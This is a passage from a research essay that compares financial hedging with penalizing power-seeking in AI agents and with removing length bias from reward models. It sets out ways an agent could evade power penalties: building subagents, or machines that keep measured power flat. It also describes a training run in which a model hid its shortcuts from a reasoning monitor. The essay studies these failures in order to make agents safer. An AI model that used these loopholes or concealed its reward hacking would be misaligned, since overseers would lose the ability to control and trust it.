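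Khandani and Lo hypothesize that at least one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases to close short positions raised the prices of shares that those funds had sold short. The similar funds then lost money and cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same direction. The quick rebound supports this account, since prices would probably have stayed down if the companies had become less valuable. Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative because the evidence is indirect. In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2011) used data on individual transactions to trace the start to a short burst of selling on August 1 and a longer one on the morning of August 6. They also concluded that traders who normally steady prices had temporarily withdrawn from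 the market, beginning on August 8.

The funds' hedges against the market worked as designed, but the funds lost money through exposure to each other's positions, which had become a new common factor. Past data would have given little warning, because the same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998. Since then, far more money had gone into such strategies and their average daily return had fallen from 0.57 to 0.13 percent, so funds had to borrow more to earn as much as before. Many also used the same commercial risk models, which gave them similar holdings.

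AI agents could become crowded in a similar way if many developers subtracted the same estimate of power. Their agents would tend to avoid the resources given the most weight in that estimate and compete for useful ones given too little. Access to those resources could then become a common factor that none of the hedges removes. Nobody has tested this, but the possibility is a reason to measure exposures with the other agents present.

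### Re-estimation and its lag

We can respond to these changes by continuing to measure, but it is hard to choose how much past data to use. *The Reactive Beta Model* (Valeyre, Grebenkov and Aboura, 2019) explains that a beta estimated from many past days misses recent changes, while one estimated from only a few days is very noisy. Its method gives the latest day a weight of 1/90 and each earlier day slightly less than the day after it.

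Suppose an exposure suddenly rises from 1 to 1.6. With these weights, and ignoring noise, the estimate is about 1.17 after 30 days and 1.38 after 90. A full hedge based on these estimates leaves exposures of 0.43 and 0.22. If the exposure rises steadily instead, the estimate stays about 90 days behind.

This lag is most expensive in a crisis. Valeyre and colleagues tested a strategy based on the difference between high-beta and low-beta US shares. Hedged with standard betas, it had a correlation with the market of about 0.26 in absolute value over 2000–2015, and about 0.6 during the market stress of 2008. By their estimate, a fund using this strategy could have lost 9.6 percent as the market fell by 40 percent. Their own model adjusts a share's beta as soon as the share's price falls relative to the market, which reduced the correlation over the whole period to about 0.17.

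Unlike investors, a designer who can calculate attainable utilities directly does not have to wait for new returns. When the railway opens a new line, the designer can recalculate every exposure the same day. But the designer first has to notice the change and retrain any neural networks that estimate the values. Adjusting the hedge at once, as Valeyre and colleagues do, may also work for agents. If past tests show how exposure varies with the planning horizon, for example, the designer can update the hedge ratio as soon as the horizon changes and check it by regression later.

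Updating too readily is also dangerous, because agents can't always reverse their actions. At a hedge ratio of 1, the beach lover walks to the station to catch the train to the beach. If a noisy estimate briefly raises the ratio above 2 while the agent is waiting there, the depot becomes the better destination and the agent takes the train there instead. No train goes back, so correcting the ratio an hour later doesn't help. An investor who over-hedges for a day can usually undo the trade at a modest cost. The designer of an agent should limit how fast the hedge ratio can change and confirm any large revision with a new sample of goals before the agent takes a step it can't undo.

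## Exposure that remains when the agent optimizes

An agent can still seek power even if the designer keeps the hedge ratio up to date. The regression makes the hedge right on average over the chosen states, but the agent searches for the plan with the best hedged score. A plan can score well because it serves the goal or because the designer has underestimated how much power it brings, and a longer search turns up more plans whose power was underestimated.

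### The asset that looks safer

*Second Order Risk* (Shepard 2009) shows the same effect with two assets. Both have the same expected return and a true standard deviation of 10 percent, but investors must estimate the risk from ten past returns. A passive investor always holds the first asset, so the estimation errors roughly cancel out over many repetitions. An active investor holds whichever asset looks safer, which tends to be the one whose risk is underestimated. On average, the active investor forecasts a risk of 8.7 percent instead of the true 10 percent.

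In half the repetitions, the two investors hold the same asset and have seen the same data. They should still make different forecasts, because only one chose the asset for its low estimate. Similarly, a power estimate that is fine for a state the designer picked at random can be too low for the same state if the agent picked it for its hedged score.

Suppose each plan's value is its true power plus a goal-specific part, so the correct hedge ratio is 1. The designer's power estimates contain random errors. The errors and the goal-specific parts are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. When the agent subtracts measured power from value, true power cancels out, so the agent picks the plan whose goal-specific part minus error is highest.

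| Plans the agent compares | Average amount by which the estimate understates the chosen plan's power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.17 |

Half of the chosen plan's advantage comes from error, so the agent gives up some goal-specific value to exploit the designer's mistakes. The plan's true power is no higher than average in this example because the errors are unrelated to true power. But the designer believes it is lower. This gap grows slowly because large errors are rare in a normal distribution, and it would grow faster if extreme errors were more common.

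### The correction for a whole portfolio

The bias can be much larger when an optimizer combines hundreds of assets, because it can exploit errors in every estimated correlation. Shepard considers the portfolio with the highest expected return relative to its risk, based on $T$ past returns for each of $N$ assets. Its true variance is approximately

$$\text{forecast variance} \times \left(1 - \frac{N}{T}\right)^{-2}.$$

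With 500 assets and four years of daily returns, $N/T$ is about one half, so the correction doubles the forecast standard deviation. Shepard's derivation also implies that the error comes equally from forecasting too little risk and from choosing a riskier portfolio than necessary. If an investor with perfect information could achieve the desired return at a risk of 10 percent, the optimizer would forecast about 7.1 percent and its portfolio would have a risk of about 14.1 percent.

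Shepard tested the correction on portfolios built from about 1,800 large US stocks, using daily returns for the ten years to April 2009. The usual forecasts were too low for the optimized portfolios but much more accurate for random portfolios of the same stocks. After the correction, the forecasts for the optimized portfolios were nearly as good as those for the random ones. Professional investors mostly use models with a limited number of factors, which reduces the problem because the number of factors replaces $N$ in the formula. But with 50 factors and 200 observations, the correction still raises the forecast by about a third.

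This formula doesn't carry over to agents, because a plan isn't a weighted sum of assets. The designer can instead re-estimate the chosen plan's power with a new sample of goals, so that the errors in the new estimate had no influence on the agent's choice. This works only if the designer keeps the new estimates out of training, because otherwise the agent can learn to exploit their errors too.

### Hidden bets

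Random errors in a portfolio's factor exposures partly cancel across many shares. Shepard is more worried about "coherent" errors, which line up with the fund's reasons for buying.

Suppose a fund aims to buy cheap shares and measures cheapness by comparing a company's earnings with its share price. Its risk model also has a factor for cheapness, but that factor uses book value (the company's assets minus its debts) instead of earnings. The two measures mostly agree. The optimizer offsets the fund's exposure to the risk model's factor and then buys heavily where the measures differ, for example in companies that look cheap on earnings but not on book value. The risk model shows no common risk among these shares. If they do rise and fall together, the fund has made a large unintended bet, which is a large part of its total risk because the fund has hedged nearly everything else.

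An agent can end up with a similar bet if the designer's average leaves out some form of power. For example, the average might include many goals that need money and few that need influence over people. Suppose true power is measured power plus an unmeasured part, which is unrelated to measured power and again has a standard deviation of 0.05. A hedge ratio of 1 removes the measured part but leaves the agent with a reason to seek the unmeasured part. If the agent compares 1,000 plans, the one it chooses has on average 0.11 more true power than a typical plan. Measured power doesn't rise, and the hedged score has zero covariance with it, so the designer won't detect the problem with the usual check.

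Shepard's remedy is to turn the part of the fund's return signal that the risk model doesn't cover into an additional factor, so that the optimizer accounts for its risk. Kakushadze and Liew advise nearly the opposite, which is to remove from the risk model a factor that the fund is deliberately betting on. They disagree because they make different assumptions about the uncovered part. Hedging it destroys the fund's advantage if it reflects skill, but ignoring it is dangerous if it is a common risk that the model has missed, which Shepard suspects is often the case unless the manager is extraordinarily skilled. The designer of an agent has the same problem with the goal-specific remainder, because the regression can't separate task value from unmeasured power.

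### How neutral market-neutral funds are

Even professional investors who promise neutrality often fail to deliver it. In the early 1990s, the timber company Weyerhaeuser sued the fund manager Geewax Terker over whether it had followed a market-neutral strategy. Geewax Terker settled for $8 million, almost as much as Weyerhaeuser had given it to manage.

Patton's *Are “Market Neutral” Hedge Funds Really Market Neutral?* tests funds' monthly returns from April 1993 to April 2003 against the S&P 500 and proposes five definitions of neutrality that go beyond zero correlation. Each definition has a counterpart for agents, but some change direction. Investors worry about unusually large losses, whereas a designer has to worry about unusually high scores, because an agent picks the plans that score highest.

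| Neutrality | Meaning for a fund | Meaning for a hedged agent | Market-neutral funds that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Returns have no straight-line relation to the market | Hedged scores have zero covariance with power | 28.1% |
| Mean | The expected return is the same whatever the market does | The average hedged score is the same at every level of power | 28.0% |
| Variance | The spread of returns doesn't depend on the market | The spread of hedged scores doesn't depend on power | 4.0% |
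| Value at risk | The threshold for the worst 10 percent of returns doesn't depend on the market | The threshold for the best 10 percent of scores doesn't depend on power | 0% |
| Tail | A market crash doesn't make an extreme loss more likely | Extreme power doesn't make an extremely high score more likely | 6.7% |
| Complete | Returns are statistically independent of the market | Hedged scores are statistically independent of power | 28.1% |

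About 5 percent of truly neutral funds would fail each test by chance. Of the market-neutral funds, 29.2 percent failed a joint test that excluded tail neutrality. When Patton counted only the kinds of dependence that a cautious investor would dislike, 20.5 percent failed, just above the 18.75 percent needed to reject neutrality for the whole group. The market-neutral label is still informative, since 50 to 86 percent of funds in the four other categories failed the general test.

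An index of market-neutral funds passed all the tests, apparently because the funds' exposures offset each other. The designer of a single agent can't count on such offsetting.

The low failure rates for variance, value at risk and tail neutrality are weak evidence of neutrality, because most funds had too little data. The median market-neutral fund had only 42 months of returns. Patton could run the value-at-risk test on 59 funds and the tail test on just 15, one of which failed. These were the funds that had survived longest, perhaps because they were more neutral than the rest. Patton also removed the market's effect on the mean and variance before testing value at risk. Without this step, 13.8 percent of the funds tested failed.

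### Stale prices

Some funds look neutral because their reported returns respond late to the market. *Do Hedge Funds Hedge?*, by Clifford Asness, Robert Krail and John Liew, points out that many funds hold assets that rarely trade and often have no fresh price at the end of the month. If the market falls in March, a fund may not report its whole loss until May. Comparing the fund's returns with the market's returns in the same month therefore understates its beta.

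The standard correction adds earlier months to the regression:

$$R_t = \alpha + \beta_0 M_t + \beta_1 M_{t-1} + \beta_2 M_{t-2} + \beta_3 M_{t-3} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $R_t$ is the fund's return and $M_t$ the market's return in month $t$. The fund's full exposure is the sum of the four betas. Lux (2001), in *Beta Blocker*, reports the results for an index of 337 hedge funds from 1994 to 2000. The simple beta was 0.37, which suggested that the funds had beaten a stock investment with the same exposure by 2.6 percentage points a year. The corrected beta was 0.84, and investors would have earned 4.5 points a year more in a stock index.

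Many in the industry objected. One investor told Lux that stale prices were a problem for only a minority of funds, and nobody could say exactly how many hard-to-trade assets the funds held. Critics also pointed out that the three researchers ran a hedge fund, AQR, and could use the study to market it. About 25 years later, in AQR's *Should Hedge Funds Hedge?*, Asness still defends the result but stresses that the complaint is about the fees, not market exposure itself.

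Estimates of attainable utility can lag, like stale prices, when a designer monitors a deployed agent with neural networks that learn from its experience. Calculating attainable utilities directly avoids this problem. If the agent buys computing hardware, measured power may rise at once, while the estimated value of the agent's own goal rises only after the network has learned from the agent's use of the hardware. The estimated exposure would then be too low. The designer can correct this by regressing changes in the goal's estimated value on both current and earlier changes in power.

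A fund has some freedom in pricing an asset that hasn't traded, and Asness, Krail and Liew leave open whether funds use that freedom to delay price changes on purpose. An agent that supplies its own value estimates would have similar freedom, so the designer should get the estimates from another source.

### Neutrality in extreme cases

Most of the damage an AI agent could do probably lies in plans that bring extreme power, so tail neutrality matters more than the other kinds. Adapted to agents, Patton's measure of tail dependence is

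$$\tau = \lim_{q \to 0} \Pr\left[\text{score in the top } q \mid \text{power in the top } q\right].$$

Here $q$ is a fraction of all plans. If $\tau$ is zero, the most powerful plans almost never have the highest hedged scores. If $\tau$ is positive, some of them do, no matter how extreme the plans we consider.

A hedge can have zero covariance with power and still fail badly when the agent optimizes. Suppose there are 100 ordinary states, with power spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, and one state of near-total control, with power 1. The goal's attainable utility is 0.2 times power in the ordinary states and 1 in the state of near-total control, which guarantees success.

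If the designer tests only the ordinary states, the hedge ratio is 0.2 and the hedge looks perfect, because every ordinary state has a hedged score of 0. Near-total control, however, has a hedged score of 0.8. Including it in the regression raises the hedge ratio to about 0.42 and makes the covariance between hedged score and power zero over all 101 states. The agent still picks near-total control, the most powerful state, because its hedged score is 0.58 and no ordinary state scores above 0.

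A wider spread of scores among high-power plans can also lead an agent towards power. An agent that picks the highest-scoring plan benefits from variance, which investors dislike. Suppose 100 low-power plans and 100 high-power plans both have an average hedged score of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the low-power plans and 0.10 for the high-power plans. If the scores are normally distributed, the best low-power plan scores about 0.13 on average and the best high-power plan about 0.25. The agent usually chooses a high-power plan, even though power doesn't change the average score.

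Ordinary experience contains few extreme states, so a designer, like Patton, has little data on them. Unlike Patton, the designer can create them in simulation and check the hedge there. A cap on the power of each state would also rule out the state of near-total control in this example, as long as measured power is high there.

### A loophole in measured power

A sufficiently capable agent could keep its measured power low while still gaining power. Turner raised this problem for attainable utility preservation, which penalizes changes in the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals. Agents mostly gain power because it helps them achieve their own goals. If we select hard for plans that serve an agent's own goal without changing the auxiliary measure, we may find plans that make the agent much better able to achieve that goal.

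Suppose the only auxiliary goal is survival. The agent could build a machine that monitors its behavior and, if the agent ever starts to pursue survival for its own sake, limits it to its original chance of surviving. The measure is how well the agent could survive if it tried, so its value would stay the same however much the agent gained in other ways.

The same trick works against a hedge. Suppose an agent has a hedge ratio of 1.6 and a plan that raises the attainable utility of its own goal from 0.2 to 0.9. If power rose by the usual amount for such a gain, about 0.44, the hedge would cancel the benefit. If the agent can keep measured power flat, its hedged score rises by the full 0.7. In the regression, the whole gain appears in the goal-specific remainder, which the designer deliberately left unhedged.

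### Penalizing the agent's own ability

Turner proposes fixing this by using the agent's own reward function as the auxiliary goal. An agent may be able to gain power without improving its measured ability to survive, but when the auxiliary goal is its own, the measure captures any improvement in its ability to pursue that goal. The agent maximizes its reward minus a penalty, which can never be worth more than the reward alone. Limiting what the agent could attain for the original reward therefore also limits what it can attain for the penalized reward.

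The final version of the penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\lambda\, \frac{\max\left(\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s') \mid a\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s') \mid \varnothing\right],\; 0\right)}{V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\varnothing$ again means doing nothing. Each part of the formula deals with a different problem:

- The numerator compares the value of the next states and leaves out the reward for the current step. Otherwise the agent would pay a penalty just for doing its job. This is safe only if it is safe for the agent to pursue immediate reward.
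- The maximum removes the penalty for losses. The agent can then use up a one-time opportunity or choose a milder plan than the optimal one without paying for it.
- The denominator is what the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. Turner expected the last gains in ability to be the most dangerous, since going from 90 to 99 percent of the maximum might require taking power away from people. Dividing by the agent's total ability would make the penalty shrink as the agent became more capable. Dividing by the cost of inaction keeps it large for an agent that follows its best plan. If that cost is zero, doing nothing is already optimal, and the agent does nothing.

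The designer starts with a large $\lambda$ and lowers it until the agent does something useful. This is safe only if the penalty is much larger for catastrophic plans than for reasonable ones, and nobody has shown that this holds in a rich environment.

A hedge targets only the part of a gain that comes from power, while this repair penalizes the whole gain, so the designer no longer needs to measure power or estimate an exposure. The agent can no longer avoid the penalty by shifting a gain between power and goal-specific value, but the repair also penalizes goal-specific gains as heavily as gains from power.

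The two approaches differ in the four-state example. If an agent with goal a moves from {b, c, d} to {a}, its power falls from 0.75 to 0.25, but the own-goal penalty still penalizes it because it can now reach its goal. If it moves from {a} to {a, b, c, d}, its power rises from 0.25 to 1, but the penalty is zero because it could already reach a. Turner argues that an agent has no reason to seek power that doesn't help with its own goal. But the agent might still gain such power by accident, and people might later give it a different goal.

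Shepard's remedy for hidden bets similarly adds the fund's own return signal to the list of risks. The fund can still bet on the signal if the expected return justifies the risk. If it were exactly neutral to the signal, it would have nothing left to bet on. The own-goal penalty likewise has to be partial, because an agent that could never improve its prospects would be useless for most tasks.

### Subagents

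Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected that an agent could avoid these penalties by building a subagent with the same goal and then staying idle forever. Doing nothing is never penalized, and the penalties don't apply to the subagent, which could gain as much power as it likes.

The agent still has to avoid a penalty while it builds the subagent. If the designer uses auxiliary goals, the agent can program the subagent to help or hinder it just enough to keep the agent's ability to achieve those goals constant. The subagent would need to do this only if the agent started to pursue one of those goals, which it never will.

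Turner replied that this doesn't work so easily with the own-goal penalty. To keep the penalty low, the subagent would have to limit the agent's ability to achieve the very goal they share, which removes the reason for building it. Armstrong answered that the right timing gets around this. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to build the subagent. If it finishes on time, the subagent restrains it for one step and then starts work. If the agent pauses once and finishes a step late, the subagent starts work immediately. The subagent starts at the same time in both cases, so at every step the agent's prospects are the same whether it keeps building or does nothing, and the penalty stays at zero.

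Armstrong concluded that the deeper problem is that an agent able to limit its own future actions can change its attainable utility without giving up anything it wants. Turner largely agreed, but thought the weak point was the comparison with doing nothing and hoped a better design would fix it, as had happened with earlier objections.

A hedge is even more vulnerable to subagents. Suppose the hedge ratio is 1, and an agent's power and the attainable utility of its own goal are both 0.8. The agent gives all its resources to a subagent that shares its goal but doesn't take orders. The agent can no longer achieve much else, so its measured power falls to 0.1. The attainable utility of its goal stays at 0.8 because the subagent will pursue that goal. The hedged score rises from 0 to 0.7, so the hedge rewards the agent for handing over its power.

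The designer could count the subagent's power as the agent's own, but would then have to define a subagent. A boulder that the agent sets rolling and a machine that it programs can both advance the agent's plan after the agent stops acting, and it's hard to say what either could have done instead. Measuring how well *anyone* could achieve the agent's goal would avoid the need for a definition, but would give the agent a reason to stop people from getting better at achieving that goal.

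By 2021, Turner had become more pessimistic. On the podcast AXRP, Turner doubted there was a clean way to stop a utility-maximizing agent from seeking power, but thought that penalizing very large gains in the agent's ability to pursue its main goal might still work. Turner also expected competition to undermine even a successful penalty. If developers can choose how much impact to allow, each has a reason to allow a little more than its rivals, and one of them may go too far.

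## Removing an unwanted factor from language models and learned rewards

Nobody appears to have trained an agent with a hedge against power, so we can't check how one would behave. But AI researchers have spent years trying to remove another shared factor, the length of an answer, from the rewards that train language models. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score answers. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. People often prefer longer answers, so the reward model learns to favor length, and the language model learns to pad its answers. Length is easier to hedge than power because we can measure it by counting words.

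### Taking length out of a benchmark

The simplest correction uses a regression. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied one to a popular benchmark in which a language model answers 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline model's answer, and the benchmark reports how often the tested model wins. They predict the result with

$$\Pr(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta L}{\sigma}\right) + \psi\gamma_x\right),$$

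where the logistic function turns any number into a probability. $\theta$ is the model's general quality relative to the baseline, and $\psi\gamma_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so a very long answer gains little over a long one. The coefficient $\phi$ is the model's exposure to length. To correct the win rate, Dubois and colleagues set $\Delta L$ to zero and recalculate it.

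They tested the correction by asking models to be either concise or as detailed as possible:

| Model | Original win rate, concise to detailed | Corrected win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |

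The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 could still gain 12 points by giving more detail. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap grew slightly in percentage points, though it shrank relative to the model's win rate. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, since a detailed answer can be more useful. After the correction, the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

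A developer can exploit the correction by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters. The regression then attributes their losses to length instead of quality. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the corrected win rate was 25.9 percent, up from 3.7 percent without the correction. They reduced it to 12.2 percent by shrinking $\phi$ towards zero, much as investors shrink uncertain betas. A power hedge produced a similar error with goal c in the four-state example.

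The regression also requires both long and short answers from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, so its correction may be inaccurate for a model that nearly always gives long answers.

### A separate output for length

Correcting a benchmark doesn't change the reward that a language model trains on. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tackled the reward itself in *ODIN* (2024). Their reward model has two outputs, one for quality ($r^Q$) and one for length ($r^L$), and their sum has to predict which answer people prefer. During training they also minimize

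$$\left|\rho(r^Q, L)\right| - \rho(r^L, L),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation with answer length $L$. This pushes length out of the quality score and into the length score. They then throw away the length score and train the language model on quality alone.

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of score with length (Kendall's tau) | 0.422 | 0.008 |
| Agreement with people's choices | 70.1% | 69.2% |
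| Agreement when people chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Agreement when people chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The correlation nearly vanished, and accuracy fell by less than one point. But when people preferred the shorter answer, the reward model still ranked that answer higher less than half the time. The gap between the last two rows narrowed only from 47.5 to 37 points. Part of this gap may reflect real differences in quality, if people's preferences are clearer when they choose the longer answer. Even so, it shows that a score can be uncorrelated with length over a whole test set and still be much better at recognizing good long answers than good short ones.

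GPT-4 rated answers from the language models trained on the quality score higher than those from models trained on an ordinary reward, at equal lengths of 210 tokens or more, and human raters preferred them too. These models also did better than models trained with a fixed penalty per token. Chen and colleagues explain that the covariance between reward and length can keep changing during training because the language model's writing changes. A penalty that starts out as a full hedge may therefore become too weak or too strong.

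Later work has found length harder to remove than these numbers suggest. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that the relation between length and reward is nonlinear, and fits a curve to it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compared several debiased reward models on RM-Bench, and the best still had a correlation of 0.468 with length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures reward models' biases toward paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks as well as length.

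### Bias that moves elsewhere

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study what happens when developers correct one bias and then train on the corrected reward. In their framework, the standard correction is

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g\,\phi(x,y),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$, $\phi$ is the unwanted feature and $g$ is its regression coefficient. This is the same formula as a power hedge, with length in place of power. It makes the coefficient zero on the data used for the regression, but the language model then trains on its own answers, where the coefficient is generally not zero.

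They trained a small Llama model with three different penalties on length. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test stayed the same, but its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Its stated confidence rose on average from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less informative. The chance that a correct answer carried more confidence than a wrong one fell from 72 to 65 percent. None of these changes appeared in the runs without a penalty, so the training alone didn't cause them.

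Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to earn reward shifted from length to confidence. Phrases that express doubt take up space, and reward models tend to score them lower, so a model trained to be brief is likely to drop them. Some of the lost accuracy may simply come from shorter answers leaving less room for reasoning. A power hedge could cause both problems, since an agent that gives up money might rely more on influence over people and do its task worse.

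They also tested a published correction that removes the average relation between length and reward. Across all AlpacaEval questions, it cut the average size of the correlation between the two from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, four of the five corrected reward models tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of these four the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

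A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to each of two questions:

| Question | Length of answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 2.0 |
| First | 200 | 1.0 |
| Second | 300 | 2.5 |
| Second | 400 | 1.5 |

The correlation between length and score over all four answers is zero, yet the shorter answer to each question scores higher. A language model never chooses between answers to different questions, so the overall correlation doesn't describe its incentives. A power hedge can fail in the same way, as it did for goal a when the agent chose between only two of the four states.

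Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or removes too much. This holds even if the score uses the true quality of every answer. Their proof keeps the test data, the reward and the correction the same and varies only the language model at the start of training, which is enough to change the outcome. They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough to establish success.

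Their remedy is to train one model on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, then compare how the two behave. Developers should track true performance and other features that might have changed, such as confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Even then, the comparison can't detect a shift to something nobody measured.

### Erasing a direction inside the network

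Instead of correcting the final score, researchers can remove information about a factor from a network's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its output. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, took concise and verbose correct answers to the same maths questions and averaged a reward model's activations for each kind. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$ that represents verbosity. They then removed each activation's component in that direction:

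$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

They do this just before the last step, where a reward model usually computes its score as a weighted sum $w \cdot h$. The new score is then

$$w \cdot h' = w \cdot h - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h).$$

This is also a hedge. The network's internal measure of verbosity is $p \cdot h$, and the hedge ratio, $w \cdot p$, comes from the reward model's weights instead of a regression.

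In an older reward model with a strong preference for length, the method reduced the rank correlation between scores and length from 0.611 to 0.067 on a separate test. Developers had trained several newer models on data chosen to remove this preference, and these models sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. Removing the verbosity direction reduced this over-hedging too. Across five reward models, the removal lowered average accuracy on a general test only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

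Fein and colleagues also tested the correction on sets of 64 answers to the same question. It reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval questions and from 0.076 to 0.007 on maths questions. On the maths questions, the highest-scoring answer was also correct slightly more often (62.8 percent of the time, up from 62.1). This is better evidence than a correlation over the whole dataset, but they didn't train a language model on the corrected rewards.

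LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) is a more general method of this kind. It changes the activations as little as possible while making their covariance with a chosen concept zero. A linear classifier, which predicts from a weighted sum of the activations, then cannot detect the concept any better than by always guessing the same answer. If the concept is either present or absent, the average activations are the same in both cases. The method of Fein and colleagues also makes these averages equal for the answers they used to find the direction, but neither method guarantees this for new data.

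Later layers of a network may still recover the concept, because they can combine activations nonlinearly. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and the concept is present when they are equal. Each activation has zero covariance with the concept, so LEACE changes nothing. But the product of the activations is +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it isn't. If power depended on such a combination, for example money that is useful only with permission to spend it, the network could still compute power exactly after LEACE had erased all linear information about it.

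Linear removal can also destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on questions the models could answer correctly, but added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the user's wrong answer 24 to 63 percent of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this error without reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other harm. The network appears to represent flattery and justified agreement in much the same direction. A direction for power could similarly overlap with the one for competence at the task.

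Removing only part of a direction sometimes works better than removing all of it. The right amount depends on the model, just as the right hedge ratio depends on the goal. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between reward models' preferences for high or low stated confidence and whether the answer was correct. In one model, fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left it at 0.35.

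Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are similar directions for character traits in language models. Researchers compute one by comparing a model's average activations when it shows a trait, such as sycophancy, with those when it doesn't. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait, or subtract a fixed multiple of it from the activations to make the trait less common. Subtracting the same vector shifts all activations equally, so their covariance with the trait at that layer stays the same. This is more like lowering a portfolio's average return than removing its beta. A vector for power-seeking would also describe how a model tends to behave, not how much its goals benefit from power.

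### Penalizing the sign instead of the behavior

The danger of penalizing a measured sign is clearest in an accident at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high grade without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

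If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. A monitor that counted only suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This suggests that penalizing the reasoning stopped the model from mentioning shortcuts, though it doesn't show that the penalty made the model take more of them. A designer who hedges against a written sign of power, such as plans to acquire accounts or computing hardware, could get the same result. The agent would write about power less often but might seek it just as much, and the designer would lose a useful warning.

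### Measuring power-seeking in language models

Researchers have done much less of this kind of testing on power than on length. The main early attempt was MACHIAVELLI, the 2023 benchmark of text games used in the comparison of steering methods above. It contains 134 games, with labels from GPT-4 for what happens in each scene. Language models playing the games did less harm but scored fewer points when a prompt asked them to behave morally.

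In the earlier comparison, penalizing harmful actions during training also removed most of the agents' extra power and lowered their scores only slightly, probably because power and harm often went together. With length and confidence, by contrast, penalizing one feature increased another. A penalty on one feature can lower or raise a correlated one, depending on how they are related, so a designer can't assume that reducing one kind of power will reduce the others.

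The power score also doesn't measure attainable utility, which depends on everything a player could still do. The score only adds up what the player does and gains in the scenes it visits, so a player could have a low score and be one move away from taking control of a kingdom. Training an agent to lower the score would penalize that move, but not getting into a position to make it.

Newer tests use more realistic situations. In summer 2026, Anthropic looked for misconduct in simulations with frontier models from six companies, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4. The company separated harmful compliance, where a model does something harmful because a user asked, from cases where the model acts on motives of its own. This distinction matters for a hedge because changing how much a model's own goal depends on power may not stop it from taking over an account when a user tells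 it to.

Training can greatly change such behavior, as reinforcement learning did in OLMo-3. But none of these tests calculates how well the models could achieve different goals, so a large drop in the behavior could mean that a model's goals depend less on power, that it has become more obedient, or that it recognizes the test.

The length experiments suggest a better first test of a power hedge. A designer could use a small environment where attainable utility can be calculated exactly, so that measurement error can't explain a failure. They would train some agents with the hedge and others without it, then compare the power of the states the agents enter, how well they do the task, and whether they gain forms of power that the average leaves out. The agents should face some choices where they need power for the task and some where they don't, because a hedge that works should mostly change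 the second kind.

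## Neutrality about shutdown, and objectives built on human power

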